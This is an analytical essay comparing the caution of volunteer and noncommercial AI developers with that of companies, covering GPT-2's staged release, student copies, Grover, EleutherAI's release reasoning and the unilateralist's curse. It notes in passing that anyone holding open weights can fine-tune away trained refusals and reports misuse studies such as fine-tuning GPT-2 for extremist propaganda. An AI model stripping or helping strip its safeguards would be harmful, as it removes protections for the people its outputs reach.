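# Volunteer and Noncommercial AI Development: Was It More Cautious Than Commercial Development?

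## The question and the groups that test it

A noncommercial AI developer is a person or group, whether volunteer, nonprofit, academic or publicly funded, that builds and releases AI models without selling them. Such developers became a visible part of the field in 2019, when students set out to copy a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word and can then write at length. Volunteer collectives, research consortia and nonprofits followed. The best known are EleutherAI, a collective that began in an online chat group and built free counterparts to the models of the company OpenAI; BigScience, a research consortium that trained a model called BLOOM; and LAION, a German nonprofit that compiles image datasets.

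People disagree about why AI development is risky, and many critics of the industry blame its recklessness on competition for profit. If they are right, these groups, which had nothing to sell, should have taken more care than companies did. We can now check that against seven years of releases.

### The claim about profit

The best-known wording comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who said in 2021 that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism". Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) builds on that line by distinguishing technological problems, such as a model mixing up facts, from problems of incentives, such as who pays for the model's energy. In the passage reproduced in kottke.org's *Ted Chiang*, Chiang added that technology and capitalism are so intertwined that it is hard to distinguish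 them. Noncommercial development is one of the few settings where anyone can try to study AI apart from commercial incentives.

Chiang had made the underlying argument in a 2017 essay, which New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses of future AI* (2022) quotes at length. Technologists worried about a machine that, told to pick strawberries, would cover the whole Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang replied that corporations are already machines of this kind. The people who run a corporation can presumably step back and ask whether their course is a good idea, but the market does not reward them for it, and in time they "replace their own judgment of what 'good' means with 'whatever the market decides'". In *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, a conversation with Crockett (2025), Chiang asked why a big company behaves so much worse than most of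 its employees. On this view the fault lies in the institution, and the same engineers would do better in a different one.

In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) explains why companies have little financial incentive to test AI systems for safety. Powerful and autonomous systems are profitable, and testing them takes staff, computing time and months of delay. Any harm a system does falls mostly on people outside the company (economists call this an externality), so the company saves little by preventing it. A rival that skips the tests also reaches the market first. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told an interviewer that under such pressure good intentions do not particularly matter. Lovely's example is Google, which declared a "code red" over competition from OpenAI and rushed out its chatbot, Bard, although employees had called it "a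 pathological liar".

In *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, Lovely gave Robinson a second example. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to keep a superintelligent system in line with human values, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. A year later the company had disbanded the team, both its leaders had left, and press reports said the team never received the computing power. Both examples fit the claim, but they can't establish it because nobody knows what a developer with the same technology and no investors would have done.

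The claim implies that noncommercial development would be more cautious. A group that sells nothing loses no market share by delaying, and no investor presses it to launch. It can spend a year on tests, or decide against release, without losing income. One step in Lovely's argument still applies, though, because the harm from a bad release falls on strangers whatever the motive.

Chiang makes the bolder prediction that people free of the market keep the habit of asking whether a thing is a good idea, and so should sometimes conclude that it is not. Lovely's version is more guarded. In the same interview, he told Robinson that capitalist competition has driven many of the recent dangerous practices, but that the deeper driver is competition in general, between countries as well as firms. His article names "glory" as a motive alongside riches, and quotes a developer at a leading laboratory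 who thought the laboratories' leaders sought profit largely as a way to raise funds. A volunteer group that rushed out a model for glory would therefore be evidence against the claim about profit but not against Lovely's wider view. That view is also much harder to test, since hardly any developer works without rivals.

Both writers' sympathisers tend to hope for something from noncommercial work. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's book *Obsolete*, describes the book as treating the matter from above, as political economy. Lovely's announcement, *Help me launch Obsolete*, attributes the trouble to "the wrong people for the wrong reasons". Schneier on Security goes further and points to a model, Apertus, which Swiss universities, funding agencies and supercomputing centres built to serve the public. The essay lists its merits as properly licensed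 training data, existing public computers and hydropower. Those merits are real, but they concern what went into the model, and a developer can be scrupulous about that while giving little thought to what a stranger might do with a copy.

### What the groups make, and why they cannot take it back

The legal scholar Yochai Benkler used the term "commons-based production" for projects such as Wikipedia and the Linux operating system, in which many contributors work on a shared resource that anyone may use, and neither managers nor market prices decide who does what. AI fits this description only in part. Volunteers can write code and gather text in their spare time, but training a large model takes many specialised chips running together for weeks, and someone has to provide them. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) found that most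 open language models come from teams that get little outside help before releasing them. EleutherAI and BigScience are among the exceptions they identify.

Training a model produces a set of numbers called weights, or parameters. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. The first and most expensive stage of training yields a base model, which only continues the text it receives and has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Developers usually add those behaviors by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples. Several of the best-known noncommercial releases are base models.

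A model has open weights if anyone can download them. Open source AI is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, requires the weights, the code, and either the training data or a sufficiently detailed account of it. A commercial developer can meet either definition. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that the company gave away the weights of its Llama models because more users would make Llama better, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Commentators often conflate whether a developer sells anything with whether it can recall what it has released, so the cases have to keep the two separate.

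A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and sells access to the answers can watch for abuse, block a customer, quickly change the model or switch it off. A developer that releases the weights loses these powers once strangers have downloaded them. Deleting the original file does not remove the copies, and the developer does not know where they are. A licence can forbid certain uses, but only a court can enforce it, and only against someone the developer can find. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune away the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

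Users also make new models from their copies. Linåker and colleagues describe how they compress models to run on cheaper hardware, adapt them to new subjects, or train smaller models to imitate them, and then upload the results for others. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, held almost two million by the time of their study, and 1% of the models accounted for 99% of the downloads. Users quickly take up a new model and soon move on to the next. A flaw in a popular release can therefore spread within days, and any correction will miss some of the users who have moved on, which makes precautions far more valuable before the upload than after it.

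### Reasons to expect care, and reasons to doubt it

Besides having no revenue to chase, noncommercial groups have the advantage of working in public view. Outsiders can often read the data, code and discussions, and can object before a release instead of after it. Marin, a newer project that Linåker and colleagues describe, opens its whole research process from the first day. Volunteers also have less to lose by objecting, because they hold no shares. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the vast majority of employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. Lovely notes that the dismissal had disrupted a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion.

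Many of these people, however, joined for reasons that favor release. EleutherAI and BigScience have explained their work in terms of transparency, academic freedom and wider access to advanced AI. For someone with those aims, release is the point of the project, and keeping a model on a private server is close to a failure. Chiang's critique of capitalism can also be a motive for release. In the 2017 essay, Chiang was far more worried about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligence, and a reader who shares that worry has a good reason to copy a company's model and give it to everyone.

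Prestige motivates people even when they earn nothing. Lovely quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton as saying that the creation of digital superintelligence will be "the greatest intellectual achievement of all time". Ambitions are usually smaller, but research on open source software has long found that career-building is one of contributors' motives, and volunteers make their names with work that other people can use. Holding a model back adds little to anyone's reputation, except perhaps among the few people who worry about the risks.

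Lovely's complaint was that safety takes money and time. A company may be unwilling to spend them, while a group that relies on donated computing time may not have them to spend. Testing whether a model helps with something dangerous requires subject specialists and people willing to spend weeks trying to misuse it. Teaching the model to refuse requires many examples written or graded by hand.

A loose collective also often has nobody who can forbid a release, and a member who disagrees with a decision to wait can sometimes publish the work alone. In a company, a manager, a lawyer or a board can stop a release, but that power has limits. OpenAI's nonprofit board had a formal duty to humanity rather than to investors, yet within a week of Altman's dismissal he had his job back and most of the board's members had left. Later reporting attributed the dismissal more to distrust of Altman than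 to any immediate safety concern, so the episode is evidence that financial pressure can override a board, but weak evidence about what a board would do with a dangerous model.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even a field made up entirely of careful, unselfish developers would release some things it should not, because when several actors can each take a step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed this in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* and called it the unilateralist's curse.

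Suppose ten developers could each release the same model, and releasing it would do more harm than good. The release has a true value of −1, where zero is neutral, but nobody knows this. Each developer's estimate equals −1 plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each developer releases the model only if its own estimate is above zero.

For one developer to go wrong, its error must exceed +1. A normal distribution puts 84.1% of errors below that point, so the chance of a mistaken release is 1 − 0.841, or about 16%. The model stays unreleased only if all ten hold back. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.841 multiplied by itself ten times, about 0.18. The chance that at least one of them releases is therefore

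1 − 0.841¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82%.

The chance that at least one developer releases is about even with four developers and 97% with twenty. If the release is twice as harmful, with a true value of −2, a single developer errs only 2% of the time, but at least one of ten does 21% of the time. The curse is therefore worst for moderately harmful releases, about which sensible people can disagree.

This calculation doesn't include a profit motive. All ten developers want what is best for everyone, and Bostrom and colleagues stress that the risk is "not caused by self-interest". Either profit or an ideal could increase the risk by biasing the estimates upward. If a shared faith in openness leads every developer to overrate the release by half a unit, the chance that a single developer releases rises to 31%, and the chance that at least one of ten does passes 97%.

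Their historical examples include a disinterested release of this kind. In the late 1970s, when only four governments are thought to have known how the hydrogen bomb worked, staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake. They add that the problem is more serious when a step is irreversible, as releasing model weights is.

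They recommend that each actor demand more than a favourable estimate before proceeding. In one version of the model, in which the true values of possible steps also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of two actors should proceed only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. A developer should therefore treat other people's restraint as evidence against proceeding. This advice is hard to apply when a group is copying an AI model that a company has withheld, because the company may honestly judge the model dangerous or may want to protect a product. Volunteers who suspect the second motive will give the company's refusal little weight, and they may sometimes be right to do so.

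The arithmetic also describes real developers imperfectly. Groups that read the same papers and talk to each other make similar errors, and if all ten made the same error, the chance of release would fall back to 16%. More important, the calculation assumes that the release is harmful, which has to be established for any particular AI model with evidence about that model. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay that disputes the lesson, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support a general rule of restraint.

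### Four yardsticks

Statements of concern cost nothing, so the comparison rests on conduct. Four yardsticks apply to every case.

1. What did the developer withhold? It might be the whole model, the largest version for some months, or dangerous material from the training data.
2. What did the developer check before release? A test counts for more if a bad result could have stopped the release.
3. What did other people then do with the model? This takes in useful research as well as abuse, and either counts only so far as people could not have done the same with another model available at the time.
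4. What could the developer still correct afterwards? With open weights the answer is usually very little, which puts more weight on the choices made before release.

The test is imperfect because there are few such groups and their members were self-selected, often because they already believed in openness. Companies also supplied many of the groups with computing time or money, so noncommercial groups were not always free of commercial influence.

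## The copies of GPT-2 made by students in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on text from eight million web pages. When given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote a news story that included an invented scientist, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. It published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the larger versions, the training code and the dataset.

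In May OpenAI named this policy staged release. It would publish larger versions one at a time and watch how people used each one before releasing the next. A version with 355 million parameters came out that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, four academic partners studied the unpublished versions under contract.

In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation that draws on 42 interviews, Toby Shevlane reports that OpenAI's staff had a second reason for withholding the model, besides preventing misuse. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that withholding it was also "a symbolic thing". The staff thought that progress was fast and that researchers who published everything by habit would not be ready to stop when a model was truly dangerous. OpenAI was not clearly a commercial or a noncommercial developer, since it had begun as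 a nonprofit and set up a profit-making arm a month after the announcement.

### Why the delay depended on other developers

Staged release could slow the spread of GPT-2 only until someone else published an equivalent model, and OpenAI conceded from the start that other researchers could build one. They needed code, data and computing power. OpenAI's paper described the method, the text was on the public web, and Shevlane estimates that the computing cost $25,000 to $50,000, which most hobbyists could not afford but many laboratories could. Nearly 500 organisations had papers at one large AI conference in 2020, and more than half of the papers came from universities, which have little power to stop their researchers from publishing. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Any one of them could end the delay for everybody by publishing its model,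 which is the situation the unilateralist's curse describes.

### Connor Leahy's copy

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had taught himself machine learning in his free time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a technical post from June 2019, he estimated that a full-sized copy had taken him about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money. He had never worked with this type of model before. He told Shevlane that OpenAI's published code gave him about 80% of what he needed.

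Computing power was the harder problem. Leahy had access to the TensorFlow Research Cloud, through which Google lends its AI chips, called TPUs, to researchers and startups for free. The first chips he received had too little memory for the full model, and he had more or less given up when the programme's staff wrote to ask for feedback and whether he was writing anything up. He replied that he was trying to copy GPT-2 but needed a much larger machine. They lent him one, and he trained the copy on it for about a week. Leahy valued the computing at around $43,000.

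In early June Leahy announced that he would release the copy on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He had no financial motive. He assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of corporate greed, and the secrecy attracted him because, as he told Shevlane, "it was much cooler to do something scary".

He also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, who led its policy team, and two of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark described the possible abuses in more detail than the announcement had, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. After the call, Leahy was more worried about misuse but still inclined to release his copy.

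Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to build a superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris granted that GPT-2 would probably do little harm, since a program that generates babble is a small danger compared with the far more powerful systems to come. But he argued that the developers of those systems will need time to make them safe, and won't take it if their field punishes delay. Researchers therefore have to get used to waiting, and to respecting others who wait, while the stakes are still low. Staged release was an early attempt to build that habit, and a student who publicly defied it would make the next attempt harder.

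Leahy changed his mind at once. He told Shevlane that the existing norm was "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and he did not want to become the famous first case of someone refusing to cooperate. About a week after his announcement, he published his decision to withhold the model.

The argument holds even if GPT-2 was harmless, but it depends on a guess about how norms form. Researchers who are warned about a harmless model could also learn to ignore the next warning. Shevlane found some of that reaction in 2019. A powerful new ability makes a model risky but also earns its laboratory scientific credit, so many researchers took OpenAI's talk of danger as a boast.

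### A copy that did not work

Leahy then tested his model properly with OpenAI's help and found that it was far weaker than GPT-2. He published the scores in an *Addendum*. They measure perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for the next word, so lower scores are better.

| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
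| Last words of story passages (LAMBADA) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Newspaper text (Penn Treebank) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his copy was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone had been able to download since February. He had assumed that it would match the original because he had used similar hardware and followed the paper closely. His own tests misled him because he had let training text leak into the test text. He checked the model badly before announcing its release, but he gave a month's notice, which left time for other people to check it.

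Readers argued over whether Leahy had given anything up. Some called his decision purely symbolic, since a model weaker than one already public threatened nobody, and suspected that refusing on principle was also the most flattering way to escape embarrassment. Others replied that he had promised beforehand to listen, had read every message he received, and had not given in to the prestigious people at OpenAI, as someone seeking status would have. Leahy accepted that the decision was largely symbolic.

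He believed that he had found the faults in his training setup and that they were easy to fix, but he chose not to fix them. He also thought that someone could save computing time by starting from his weights. But he withheld only his largest model, and had already published his training code and a smaller model. The smaller model was slightly larger than OpenAI's 355-million-parameter version, which made it the largest GPT-2 model then available to the public.

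### Grover, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL

In late May, shortly before Leahy's announcement, a team from the University of Washington and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI presented Grover. It resembled GPT-2 in design and size, but the team trained it on news articles so that it would write fake ones. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that training the largest version cost $25,000 and that people rated propaganda articles as more trustworthy after Grover rewrote them.

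The team argued for openness on the grounds that Grover was the best detector of its own articles. When they retrained the largest version as a detector, it correctly distinguished human articles from those of the largest generator 92% of the time. A smaller Grover detector was right about 80% of the time, and a detector of similar size based on Google's BERT model was right 68% of the time. The team concluded that defenders would have little to build detectors with if developers kept their generators private.

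OpenAI countered in August that a detector would probably have to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a platform screens a million articles, of which 10,000 are machine-written, with a detector that is right about 92% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 9,200 of the machine-written articles but wrongly flag about 79,000 genuine ones. Zellers and colleagues had themselves recommended that people review whatever a detector flags.

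The Grover team published the training code, the smaller generators and detectors of every size, but at first held back the largest generator. Researchers could get it by emailing Rowan Zellers, who looked up their names on Google. Zellers told Shevlane that the biggest danger was in not releasing such models, and that he had held back the largest one because an immediate release might "rub people the wrong way". In September the team released the largest generator too, reasoning that similar models were by then public.

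One of those models came from Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI published its 774-million version, they put the weights of a full-sized copy online. It scored slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the next size down. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, argued that if two master's students with no experience of language modelling could build the model, an overwhelming number of other people could too, so withholding it would mainly keep it from those who wanted to study it or build defences. They had emailed GPT-2's developers several times with technical questions but got no answer. They did not discuss the release with OpenAI's policy team, so nobody put to them the argument that had stopped Leahy.

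In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Users can set the style of its text with a code, for example to imitate posts from a Reddit forum about conspiracy theories. Critics of staged release had said that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to propagandists, and CTRL partly removed that obstacle. Salesforce's researchers had consulted the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit forum for companies and other groups, but not OpenAI's policy team. They released the model for reasons close to those of the academics: other scientists could check the work, defenders needed the tools, and researchers' self-restraint was not an adequate way to govern misuse. They asked users not to promote violence or hate with the model, and admitted in their paper that the request had no legal force.

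Each release made the next one easier. Gokaslan and Cohen built their copy by adapting Grover's training code, and the Grover team then pointed to other groups' large models when it released its own. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, it said it had kept to its original plan even though larger models had appeared, but the senior member who spoke to Shevlane admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

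### Google's free computing

Leahy, the Brown students, the Grover team and Salesforce all trained their models on Google's chips, called TPUs. Shevlane thinks this was no coincidence. Programmers have to adapt the code for a large model to a particular kind of chip, and anyone who builds on their work will find it easiest to rent the same kind. Google was competing with the chipmaker NVIDIA, and for some months in 2019 it was much simpler to train a model like GPT-2 on Google's hardware. "GPT-2 was really good marketing for their TPUs," Gokaslan told Shevlane.

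The Brown project used free computing with a list price of about $500,000. Most of it went on ten trial runs, and the first proved the best. According to Gokaslan, the staff of the Google programme were happy to help but asked the students to release the model quietly, because Leahy's announcement had drawn too much attention. Gokaslan benefited from the programme but was not an insider, and Leahy had a different theory, that somebody at Google found the whole thing funny. NVIDIA's behaviour fits Gokaslan's account better. In August the company trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code for training it on NVIDIA chips, but not the weights. An interviewee at OpenAI pointed out that the code was the part that would help sell chips.

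The students had nothing to sell, but they relied on a loan from a commercial supplier. Without it, neither Leahy nor the Brown pair would have finished a full-sized model as they did, so their copies are not examples of purely noncommercial development.

### What the delay achieved

Shevlane estimates that staged release kept a model similar to the full GPT-2 out of a malicious user's reach for about four to seven months. OpenGPT-2 appeared six months after OpenAI's announcement and CTRL appeared after seven, while OpenAI took almost nine months to complete its staged release. This was a better result than critics who called the policy futile had predicted, given that nobody could enforce it and at least half a dozen groups had the means to end it.

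*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns. OpenAI found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical knowledge, and no sign that anybody was building tools to do so. It said it could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. Its partners' results were mixed. One group showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. Another asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, but only to 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model.

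The months therefore provided time for study more than protection from any known attack. Looking back on the decision in a 2024 essay that Willison (2024) excerpts in *GPT-2 five years later*, Clark compared forecasting AI's harms to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Cost is no longer a barrier. By January 2026, according to a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, training a model to GPT-2's level took about three hours and $73, a six-hundredth of the original cost. Some researchers still recommend staged release, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes, but it suits models that few others can afford to copy.

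### Students and companies on both sides

The profit motive does not explain recklessness here. Two students and a company published full-sized models against OpenAI's wishes and gave much the same reasons, while Leahy and several firms withheld theirs. Hugging Face, which then made a conversational AI product, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did, and one of its staff told Shevlane that doing otherwise would have been unfair to OpenAI. The Israeli company AI21 thought the fear of fake news was overdone but followed OpenAI's lead out of respect for colleagues who had considered the matter carefully.

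Commercial interest sometimes favored restraint. A senior source at OpenAI told Shevlane that NVIDIA kept its weights private to avoid bad publicity, and that Microsoft, which announced a 17-billion-parameter model in early 2020, withheld the weights because of the risks of text generation. This evidence is second-hand and comes from an interested party, and Shevlane could not interview the researchers behind several of these decisions. Companies can also have ordinary business reasons for keeping a model private. Still, a firm with customers has a reputation to protect, and in 2019 OpenAI had made releasing a large language model look controversial. The Brown students faced less reputational risk, and the controversy was part of what attracted Leahy.

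The firms also had people whose job was to raise objections. Shevlane points to their lawyers, press officers and policy staff, and to internal reviews that can block a paper. A doctoral student in Europe said to Shevlane that an industrial laboratory can tell researchers on $200,000 a year to follow its norms, whereas academics are scattered across institutions and countries and answer to no common authority. Leahy had no such reviewers, and got a review only because he asked strangers for objections and OpenAI and Shlegeris replied.

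## EleutherAI's language models and its reasons for releasing them

A year after Connor Leahy decided to withhold his copy of GPT-2, he helped start a group that would copy its successor, GPT-3, and release the result for free. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers and let approved users send the model text and receive replies through an online connection called an API. In July, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a server on Discord, a chat service, for people who wanted a version they could download. They soon named the group EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty.

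EleutherAI could be expected to be more careful than other noncommercial groups because many of its members were already worried about AI. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a paper written by members, contrasts the group with BigScience and LAION, which paid little attention to the alignment problem, the problem of making very powerful AI systems do what people intend. EleutherAI's members had argued about alignment from the start.

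### A chat server with borrowed chips

EleutherAI's (2021) retrospective on its first year describes a "hobby project" that a few bored people started during the pandemic without expecting to get very far. Leahy still had access to the chips Google had lent him for his work on GPT-2. Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from outside machine learning. Anyone could join the server, and anyone who took part and called themselves a member counted as one. Members with an idea ran early experiments, recruited volunteers in the chat and asked for a share of the group's donated computing. All conversations were open to visitors, except those in a few administrative channels.

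On 2 January 2021 Stella Biderman, who would later run the organisation, announced a second donor. CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, would supply enough chips, without charge, to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, make a compressed version of the model that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. Biderman told members that they had planned to do the last two anyway, and that CoreWeave liked the idea of breaking "Microsoft's monopoly". The group had thus promised its supplier a public release a year before it had a model to examine, and withholding the model later would have meant breaking that promise.

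| Release | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (training text) | 1 January 2021 | 825 GiB, slightly more than 825 gigabytes |
| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion parameters |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 9 February 2022 | 20 billion parameters |
| Pythia (a set of models for research) | 16 December 2022 | 19 million to 13 billion parameters |

The group trained the two GPT-Neo models as practice, left them on hard drives for months and then "finally got around to" publishing them. Members had not expected anyone to care about such small models, but users downloaded them more than 100,000 times. GPT-J, which they trained on spare Google chips, performed about as well as a mid-sized version of GPT-3 that OpenAI was selling.

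GPT-NeoX-20B took longer because of a worldwide chip shortage. According to its second retrospective, EleutherAI announced the model on 2 February 2022 and promised the weights for 9 February, partly to motivate its own volunteers. CoreWeave and a partner were already offering the model through a new online service. Members spent the week in "a mad dash of writing, benchmarking, and analysis". *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) groups the tests into language, mathematics and factual knowledge. None was designed to show whether the model could help someone do harm, and EleutherAI had set the release date before it finished testing. The announcement gave a week's notice and pointed readers to a channel where they could discuss the model, whereas in 2019 Leahy had given a month's notice and asked strangers to talk him out of releasing his copy.

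Several leading members then left for companies, and activity on the server declined. Biderman concluded that the group could not keep people if it taught them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asked them to work for free. With help from the company Stability AI, she spent the summer of 2022 planning how to turn the collective into a nonprofit research institute. EleutherAI's *The View from 30,000 Feet* announced the institute, funded by donations and grants, in early 2023. By then, more than twenty regular contributors were working full-time. Leahy, who had stepped down as a leader, joined the board.

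### The case for release

By mid-2021, EleutherAI had published its reasons for releasing large language models in a post called *Why Release a Large Language Model?*. The group called AI safety one of the most important problems of the day, "if not the most important", and said that after long discussion members were "quite certain" that releasing a model like GPT-3 would do more good than harm.

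EleutherAI's first reason for releasing its models was that safety researchers need access to model weights. A researcher using an API sees only a model's inputs and outputs. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires researchers to measure and alter its internal activity. Some abilities also appear only in larger models, so researchers cannot study them in small ones. Since GPT-3 had been in use for a year without disaster, EleutherAI inferred that models of that size were safe enough to release while there was still time to learn from them.

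The best-supported part of the case for release is that public models make research possible. Black and colleagues list papers on the limits and ethics of language models that relied on earlier public releases, and Leahy later pointed to a study from David Bau's laboratory that used GPT-J to work out how to edit the facts a model has stored. But demand was less consistent than this argument suggests. EleutherAI offered partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, so that people could study how a model learns, but it had received no serious requests by the time of the second retrospective. The Pythia models, which were smaller but designed for that kind of study, appeared in two other papers within a week. For some questions, at least, a well-planned set of small models was more useful than a single large one.

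The argument also shows only that researchers need the weights, not that everyone should have them. In 2019 OpenAI had shared unpublished versions of GPT-2 with academic partners under contract, and the Grover team had sent its largest generator to researchers who wrote in. EleutherAI wanted to reach people without money or connections, whom such vetting tends to exclude, and a group of pseudonymous volunteers was poorly placed to vet anyone. Still, the post does not explain why EleutherAI ruled out sharing the weights only with researchers.

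EleutherAI's second point is that OpenAI had already done more than 99% of the damage by publishing its paper on GPT-3. The paper showed that a developer could get a far more capable model simply by making a known design bigger. EleutherAI's post borrows a remark about the atomic bomb, that the only secret was that it was possible. The 99% figure is best read as "nearly all", since nobody measured it.

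One estimate gives the claim some support. Developers must choose many settings before training a model, such as how fast it adjusts to each batch of text, and EleutherAI took its settings from those published for GPT-3. *Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that this saved the GPT-NeoX-20B project roughly two weeks. A full list of settings would save someone copying a model like GPT-3 between 1% and 20% of the computing cost. The technical details were therefore worth much less than the news that the method worked.

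But the same figures suggest that most of the work remained after the paper came out. EleutherAI needed nineteen months, a donated cluster of 96 high-end chips and some gifted engineers to produce a model about a ninth the size of GPT-3. The post argued that if "a bunch of random volunteers on the internet" could build a model the size of GPT-3, just about anyone could. The volunteers had not built one at the time, and they never did. In the draft paper released with the weights, Black and colleagues describe many aspects of training large models as "effectively a folk art", known only to staff at a few companies. A few pages later, they argue that the details of building one hardly matter, since so many groups have managed it. Either way, someone who downloads finished weights doesn't need the skills or hardware to train a model. The 99% figure is plausible for the harm that comes from well-equipped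 laboratories learning a new method, but it doesn't cover harm from people who could never have trained a model themselves.

EleutherAI's third point was that the damage from language models would be very unevenly spread, with the most dangerous 1% of actors responsible for more than 99% of it. Those actors have money, and the post lists half a dozen large models that companies and institutes in the United States, China and South Korea had already trained. If the most dangerous actors cannot be stopped, keeping the weights from everybody else achieves little. The post compares language models to Photoshop, and argues that society coped with faked photographs by learning about them rather than by banning the software. It also calls the alarm "security theatre", since a company gives up nothing by keeping its model behind a paid API and calling that a safety measure.

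The estimate about the top 1% is given without evidence, and its accuracy probably depends on the harm. It fits state propaganda better than fraud or harassment, where many small offenders can together do serious damage. The list of rival models also proves less than it seems to. A dozen organisations could build such a model, but most kept theirs private, as Black and colleagues themselves complain, so in 2021 a person without a large budget still had few places to get one.

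The post does not address the argument that had changed Leahy's mind in 2019, when Buck Shlegeris persuaded him that researchers should practise waiting while the stakes are low. That argument applies equally to a harmless copy of GPT-3. EleutherAI could have replied that the situation had changed. OpenAI was now selling access to its model rather than asking for time to study it, so a volunteer who held back would mostly have been protecting OpenAI's product.

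By February 2022 the group was also arguing, in the draft by Black and colleagues, that releasing GPT-NeoX-20B would do little to speed up AI research, because the organisations pushing hardest for more capable systems already had much better ones. OpenAI and Google, for example, had no need for a 20-billion-parameter model. Black and colleagues add that the conclusion "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release" and that other developers should think carefully before doing the same.

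That is probably right about the leading laboratories, but it leaves out start-ups and smaller states, which have more to gain from a model a year or two behind the best. It is also hard to reconcile with the first point, because the draft calls for models as close to the cutting edge as possible for safety research, while its reassurance about speed holds only if the model is well behind. The cutting edge also moves, so a developer who will release anything that trails the best private models will release steadily more powerful ones, and each will seem harmless compared with the best private models of its time.

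### Objections and replies on LessWrong

On LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI catastrophe write, EleutherAI had to answer critics who shared its fears. *How harmful are improvements in AI*, by Hobbhahn and Räuker, discussed "accidental acceleration", in which well-meaning safety work gives useful knowledge to people who care little about safety. They used EleutherAI as one example but said they did not want to single anybody out.

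A reply on the group's behalf argued that EleutherAI's models were so far behind the frontier that they contributed very little to the race towards more general AI. It also argued that there was a significant chance that any worthwhile alignment research would require access to large language models. Hobbhahn and Räuker accepted that open models helped safety research, but answered that if a researcher who cares about safety can benefit from the weights, "so could a non-aligned researcher".

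They searched for papers from 2021 and found 533 on safety, against at least 35,000 on machine learning and AI in general, or a little over one for every hundred. If the people who download a model are anything like the people who write papers, nearly all of them will use it for something other than safety. The release can still be worthwhile, but only if safety researchers gain a great deal from it and everyone else gains almost nothing they could not get elsewhere. EleutherAI believed both conditions held. The second is easier to defend for an engineer at Google than for a student or a small company.

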